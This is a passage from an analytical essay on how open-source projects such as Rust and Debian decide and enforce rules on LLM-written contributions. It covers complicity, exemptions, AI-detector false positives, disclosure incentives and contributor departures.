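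Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since an embryo doesn't change its nature between day 13 and day 15. Warnock herself described the choice as intuitive and perhaps sentimental. But scientists can follow the limit without deciding when a person begins to exist. Rust's policy has a similar advantage. Code generated by an LLM counts as LLM-created however much a person edits it later, so contributors don't have to estimate how much of the final version is the machine's work, as Codeberg's users must when they ask whether an LLM "mostly" wrote their project.

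The 14-day limit barely restricted scientists at first because they couldn't keep embryos alive for anywhere near that long. In 2016 two teams came within reach of it, and some scientists and ethicists then called for an extension. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a new maximum of 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a specific limit for each project that went beyond 14 days. The council argued that such research could lead to more successful IVF and fewer miscarriages.

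Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubted that the original limit was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggested it might have been only a symbol of what the public would accept, one that scientists wanted to change once it got in their way. She also noted that the scientists who promise benefits stand to gain most directly from extending it. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the limit did restrain people when it began to matter. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, both teams in 2016 ended their experiments in time to respect it, although the law bound only the British one.

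Supporters of AI restrictions should expect something similar. Rust lets most contributors use LLMs to write code only if that code is non-critical. This rule hardly limits them as long as they wouldn't trust an LLM with the most delicate parts of the compiler anyway. As models improve, the rule will block work they want to do with LLMs, and they will probably ask Rust to relax it.

### Whether compromise makes people complicit

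People who think that AI companies commit serious wrongs may object to any negotiation over the use of those companies' products. In *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, Vernon answered Nussbaum's draft by arguing that Debian should take a clear stand against generative AI and encourage other projects to do the same. On this view, agreeing to conditions on the use of generative AI would make objectors partly responsible for that use.

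Some compromises do deserve this criticism. May considers the American compromises of 1820 and 1850 morally unacceptable because they permitted slavery in Missouri and in territory seized from Mexico. He thinks that even if abolitionists had no way to end slavery at the time, the compromises would have been unavoidable but still unacceptable.

The objection is much weaker against a Debian developer who wanted a ban and ranked disclosure second. A ranked ballot let her put the ban first and still prefer labels to no labels, so she gave up nothing. Her second choice didn't help anybody use an LLM. The objection would be stronger if she had had enough votes for a ban and traded them for something she wanted more.

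Several developers helped put conflicting options on the ballot. Pierre-Elliott Bécue wrote option 4, which accepted AI-assisted work, and also seconded the ban in option 1. Levsen, who wrote the climate statement, seconded both option 4 and option 7. Seconding an option doesn't mean preferring it, so this doesn't show how either of them voted. But it is hard to call them complicit in a policy just because they wanted their colleagues to be able to choose it.

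Objectors may also worry that following a policy will look like approving of it. *Moral Compromise* (2012) distinguishes compromises that people publicly agree with from those they accept while still disagreeing in public. Rust's policy lets objectors do the second, since it records that many members think no use of AI is acceptable.

### When an exemption defeats the rule

A reviewer who declines LLM-written code on moral grounds is using an exemption for conscience. May is sceptical of such exemptions. He argues that complicity is a moral problem only if the activity really is wrong, so sincerely believing it to be wrong doesn't entitle anyone to special treatment. In his view, people who refused to serve in South Africa's apartheid-era army were justified because the system was unjust, not because they were sincere.

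By this standard, Ana would deserve an exemption only if she were right about LLMs, a test that a project can't apply when its members disagree about whether she is. Rust avoids the problem by letting any reviewer decline LLM-created changes for any reason. Nobody has to judge Ana's ethics or her sincerity, and a colleague who merely finds such code tedious can decline it too.

The exemption may not achieve what Ana wants, however. Gutmann and Thompson suggested that the state could pay for abortions only out of taxes that supporters had chosen to spend on them. May replied that opponents' taxes would then have to cover what supporters' taxes would otherwise have paid for, so opponents would still subsidise abortion indirectly. Similarly, if Ana reviews only handwritten patches, her colleagues have more time for Ben's. She avoids doing something she considers wrong, but if her concern is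 the climate, she may not have reduced LLM use at all.

Other exemptions would defeat the rule. May observes that a government trying to reduce inequality can't excuse rich people from taxes because they reasonably disagree with the policy. A ban on AI would fail too if it excused everyone who sincerely saw nothing wrong with LLMs, since those are the people it is supposed to restrain. A narrow exemption, such as one for disabled contributors who can't otherwise take part, would preserve most of the ban's effect.

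Disclosure is especially fragile because its value depends on nearly everyone taking part. Suppose contributors use AI for 30 of every 100 patches but label only 20 of them. Ten of the 80 unlabelled patches are then AI-assisted, so even if a reviewer avoids every labelled patch, one in eight of the rest will still involve AI. Under Debian's voluntary system, she can't find out the actual proportion.

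Whether an exemption is too large also depends on the rule's purpose. Debian's proposed bans exempted upstream software, which makes up most of what Debian distributes. A ban could still have kept new packagers learning and spared reviewers from poor patches. But it would have done little to stop Debian from benefiting from the companies' wrongs, because Debian would have gone on distributing LLM-written code from upstream.

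### Changing the position later

People who lose a vote have less to fear if they can reopen the decision. *Programming and GR 2026 002*, written by a voter critical of today's LLMs, says that any statement should allow for the possibility of better ones. Options 2 and 5 both allowed Debian's position to change without another general resolution. The losing side may therefore not need to win a second vote, but the position could also move further from what they want without one.

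Rust's leadership council can dissolve the LLM policy if somebody presents evidence that it is actively harming the project. If Rust sets up a committee on LLMs, the committee's rules will override the current policy. Rust labels LLM-created changes and collects them in a private channel, open to all project members, to find out whether the contributors do useful work, learn from it and come back.

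Those questions address worries about learning and quality, but not objections on climate grounds. If a member supports restrictions because of the climate, evidence that LLM users become good contributors could only weaken the case for those restrictions. A fairer review would also include questions from the losing side, such as whether AI companies have published their energy use or whether anyone has trained a competitive model on licensed work.

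Neither Rust's policy nor any of Debian's eight options sets a date for review. A fixed date would spare the losing side the work of gathering support to reopen the discussion and give them a reason to stay until then. The review would also revive an argument that many members are tired of, so a project might reasonably wait a year or two before holding one.

Members would need to decide in advance what happens if the review ends in deadlock. If the rule expires, most projects go back to having no stated policy, but if it stays in force, an experiment could become a permanent restriction.

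## What happens after a community decides

A project may be unable to tell who follows its rule on AI. Levsen conceded in option 8 on Debian's ballot that LLM use can be "hard if not impossible to detect". One complaint about such rules is that they burden only honest people, because everyone else can ignore them.

### Whether an uncheckable rule can bind

Free software projects had rules like this long before LLMs. A reviewer usually can't tell whether a contributor copied a function from her employer's private code. Many projects therefore ask contributors to vouch for their work, for example by signing the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit it.

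Even the permissive text that won at Debian contains a rule of this kind. Developers may not give an outside AI service the details of a security hole that is still secret, unless they have explicit authorisation. If a developer broke this rule privately, colleagues would probably find no evidence of it. Most people would still see a point in the rule, because each developer who follows it makes a leak less likely.

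A rule can bind people even when they could break it unnoticed. One participant in the February email thread *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* wanted Debian's ballot to distinguish between using an LLM to generate new code and using one to reorganise existing code. The participant admitted that nobody could detect the difference, but wrote that "we want to vote on what we believe is actually acceptable".

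The complaint is still partly right, because Ana is at a disadvantage if she gives up a useful tool and Ben secretly keeps using it. Whether her restraint achieves anything depends on the rule's purpose. Each person who complies helps a little if the aim is to use less electricity, but a single undetected breach defeats a rule meant to guarantee that a program contains no code of uncertain copyright status.

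### How many honest people a detector would accuse

A project might try to catch people like Ben with software that estimates whether an LLM wrote something. The danger is false positives, where the detector flags a handwritten patch as AI-assisted.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-assisted patches. The table applies this detector to the 1,281 pull requests open at Rust in August 2026, as if each came from a different person. All the table's percentages are assumptions or calculated from assumptions. A real detector's accuracy would vary with the model, the kind of text and the amount of editing.

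| Patches that used AI | False-positive rate | Honest contributors accused | AI users caught | Accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 9 | 307 | 3% |
| 30% | 5% | 45 | 307 | 13% |
| 2% | 1% | 13 | 21 | 38% |
| 2% | 5% | 63 | 21 | 75% |

In the last row, contributors wrote 1,255 of the patches by hand, and 5% of those is about 63. As more people obey a ban, a larger share of the accusations are false.

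The risk also grows with the amount of work a person submits. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, someone who submits 50 handwritten patches has a 39% chance of at least one false accusation (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice the errors would probably cluster on people whose natural style resembles an LLM's.

Human reviewers look for signs too, but the signs don't stay useful. Nelson mentioned that people had been posting "Verification: git diff --check" in their pull requests as if the command proved that their code worked, though it looks for little more than stray spaces. The first reply in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* joked that Nelson had given away the secret and reviewers would have to find another sign.

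The harm from a false accusation depends on what the project does next. Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against low-quality AI work in the policies they studied. Nearly half consisted of closing pull requests with little or no review, and another fifth of banning or blocking users. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, don't penalise AI use but reject a pull request if they suspect its author of hiding AI use. At the testing tool Vitest, maintainers label work that seems entirely automated "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds, so an honest contributor can correct a mistake with one comment. The terminal program Ghostty has a public list of people who submit bad AI work, which other projects may consult, so a mistake there could affect someone's contributions to other projects too.

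### Three answers to the enforcement problem

Geiger, who wrote Debian's proposed ban, anticipated the question of enforcement and called the ban a "statement of intent" that the community would follow in good faith. This is a reasonable answer for people who have worked together for years and care what their colleagues think of them. Suppose contributors use AI for 30 of every 100 patches, and a ban persuades two-thirds of them to stop. Even if the project caught nobody, AI-assisted patches would fall to 10 in 100.

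But good faith is a weaker basis for a rule that newcomers must follow, since they have no reputation in the project to protect and may not have read the rule. It also doesn't help the reviewer who receives one of the remaining 10 patches, because someone who breaks a ban has no reason to label the patch.

The Rust Project accepts that it can't enforce many clauses of its policy and aims instead to "remove plausible deniability". Before the policy, someone who submitted LLM-written code could say that no published rule forbade it, and moderators had to work out whether she meant well. Now each author will state in a template whether an LLM generated the code. An author who lies will get a warning and, if she does it repeatedly, possibly a ban. Moderators first look at what someone did and consider her intentions only when deciding how to respond.

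The policy cites anti-money-laundering rules as background. A bank that asks where a customer's money came from won't stop every criminal, but a criminal who wants an account has to lie, and the lie may be easier to prove than the original crime.

Rust's approach removes excuses, but if Ben answers no and the moderators suspect him, they still need some way to find out whether he used an LLM. Honest answers also bring burdens that someone who kept quiet would avoid. Authors who disclose LLM-written code must find a willing reviewer in advance and write tests, however hard that is. The experienced contributor who called Rust's treatment of such work patronising complained that the community now relegated it to the "slop" queue, and that a request for review ended up in a channel for mentoring people who use LLMs.

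If disclosure adds five hours to Ben's work and he has a 2% chance of getting caught if he lies, the punishment would have to be roughly as bad as losing 250 hours (5 ÷ 0.02) to deter him on grounds of time alone. A first warning is far milder than that. Rust therefore relies on honesty almost as much as Geiger did, although its policy makes dishonesty harder to excuse. Yang and colleagues note that contributors may fear being treated differently if they mark work as AI-assisted, and that many projects respond by promising not to police tools. Making disclosure easier would probably do more for honesty at Rust than a harsher penalty. One participant in the forum thread, replying to a programmer who uses automatic completion to spare injured wrists, thought requiring disclosure of even trivial completions was "probably overboard".

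Debian chose to encourage disclosure without requiring it. This meets the complaint about honesty most directly, since developers who say nothing aren't gaining an unfair advantage by breaking a rule that their colleagues obey. However, people who volunteer the information may still attract extra scrutiny that silent colleagues avoid. Reviewers also get less help. Help Net Security pointed out that Debian "added no new gate" and relies on the human review it already had. The same article describes a study by the security company OX Security of more than 300 software repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. Line for line, the AI-written code was no worse than human code. The problem was its volume, which led teams to drop steps, starting with reading, running and discussing the code.

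Debian forbids contributors to upload AI output blindly, but colleagues can't easily check whether someone has. They can ask the author to explain a change, which tests understanding regardless of the tool used. Such questions are fairer than AI detectors because they apply to everyone, though a contributor can paste them into an LLM and copy the answers. Nelson complained that people at Rust often did this.

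### Departures people announced

Both sides in these disputes predicted that contributors would leave, and at least one developer left Debian over the result of its vote. Debian's membership record *Antoine Le Gonidec* (2026) shows that Le Gonidec asked for emeritus status, the title for retired developers, the morning after voting closed. Bécue, who had written one of the options that accepted AI, approved the request within five hours.

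Le Gonidec had seconded four of the options that opposed or discouraged LLM use, including the ban. It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* quotes a statement in which Le Gonidec wrote of being "no longer willing to be seen as a part of Debian" and compared neutrality on LLMs to collaboration with fascism. The objection was to endorsement, since remaining a member seemed to imply approval even though nothing in the new text required Le Gonidec to use an LLM.

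Some reports made the reaction sound larger. According to the headline of *Debian autorise l'IA dans son code Linux* (Belfiore, 2026), part of the community was slamming the door, but the article mentioned only "at least one" contributor who had left. Le Gonidec didn't expect any other developer to follow, according to a longer version of the resignation message reproduced in Ludditus' personal blog post *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* Readers of It's FOSS talked about switching to BSD, a different family of operating systems, but their comments don't show that anyone did.

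Another former developer, joey, wrote in *Debian and the sirens* that he would be leaving Debian soon if he had not already left 12 years earlier. His main reason was practical, so he should not be counted as an ethical objector. He had once written a tool that spared Debian's packagers a lot of repetitive code, and he feared that people with LLMs would generate such code instead of getting rid of it.

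Resignations can also coincide with a dispute by chance. Debian's *Branden Robinson* (2026) records another move to emeritus status, which began in February while developers were discussing the first draft resolution on AI. The email *Resignation* (2026) is about a request to appeal against an action by Debian's Community Team and does not concern AI. Anyone who only counted the year's retirements would wrongly attribute his to the AI dispute.

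Dissenters can organise without leaving, as more than 80 developers did when they petitioned Node.js for a ban. A petition is evidence of opposition, but not of whether the signers would stop contributing if it failed. At Codeberg, Ronacher expected moderates to leave and マリウス regretted moving there, but neither counted departures.

### Why the numbers can't yet settle it

Most volunteers who stop contributing don't announce it. Andreas Tille, Debian's project leader, described this problem in a message published by LWN, under the heading "When stepping back goes unspoken". He thought it was easy to overlook because Debian depends on people freely choosing how to spend their time.

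Heise's *Debian: Project leader warns of developers' silent withdrawal* describes Tille's proposed remedy. A team would email developers after six months of inactivity, send monthly reminders for another six months, and then try to reach them personally. Under that timetable, a developer who silently stopped contributing on the day voting closed would get the first email at the end of February 2027. Debian might not learn until August whether she had left, and might still not know why.

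The figures for people joining Debian don't show an effect either. Giraud (2025), in *New Debian Developers and Maintainers (July and August 2025)*, listed seven new developers, including Le Gonidec, and five new maintainers, who have more limited rights to upload packages. Giraud's list for May and June 2026 has four developers and three maintainers, and the list for July and August 2026 has one developer and eight maintainers. The result of the vote can't explain the fall from seven new developers to one, because voting closed only three days before the end of August. The figures are mainly useful as a baseline for later comparison, though a poor one because a few people can change them substantially.

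No study seems to have measured yet whether a ban or a permissive policy changes how many people contribute. Hora and colleagues did not study this, but they offer their collection of policies to researchers who want to. Gentoo's ban has been in force since April 2024, which gives researchers one of the longest periods to examine.

Comparing a project before and after its decision wouldn't be enough to measure the decision's effect. Suppose a project with 200 active contributors bans AI and has 180 a year later. If similar projects without a ban lost 8% of their contributors in the same year, the ban might explain only two percentage points of the 10% fall. This estimate assumes that the projects would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if maintainers adopt bans because AI-generated patches have already overwhelmed them.

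Policies also change while people study them. Hora and colleagues found that maintainers had already revised 51% of the dedicated policy files they tracked, although most of the files were less than a year old. Some projects have taken more drastic steps that would distort any count of contributors. The maintainers of PocketBase, a database program, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders because of LLM spam, so the project's contributor numbers could fall sharply even if nobody left in protest.

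### What communities could record

A project that wants to know whether its rule works should start collecting data before the rule takes effect. It could record how many people contribute each month, how many newcomers return within six months, and how long reviewers spend on each patch. It would need the same figures afterwards, separated into people who say they use AI and people who say they avoid it.

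Rust's labels on LLM-created pull requests are a start, but they cover only people who disclose their LLM use, and those people may be more careful than the ones who don't. According to a reply in the forum thread, Rust also plans to survey maintainers and recent contributors. That would miss anyone who left long ago or never joined because of the policy, so the project would also have to contact former contributors. Debian could add an optional question about reasons to the emails that Tille proposed.

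Members may not admit to breaking a rule, but a survey can ask whether they have used AI in secret without revealing who has. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 62% of 400 people answer yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 12 from the half who answered truthfully. About 24% of members have therefore used AI in secret, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. A project could compare this estimate with the share of members who disclose their use.

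Moderators could also count false accusations. Rust's moderators already want to see cases that turn out to be innocent. If they recorded how many contributors they cleared and whether those people kept contributing, they would learn how much harm suspicion does.

None of these records would show whether a ban had helped the climate, because contributors might have taken their coding agents to another project.
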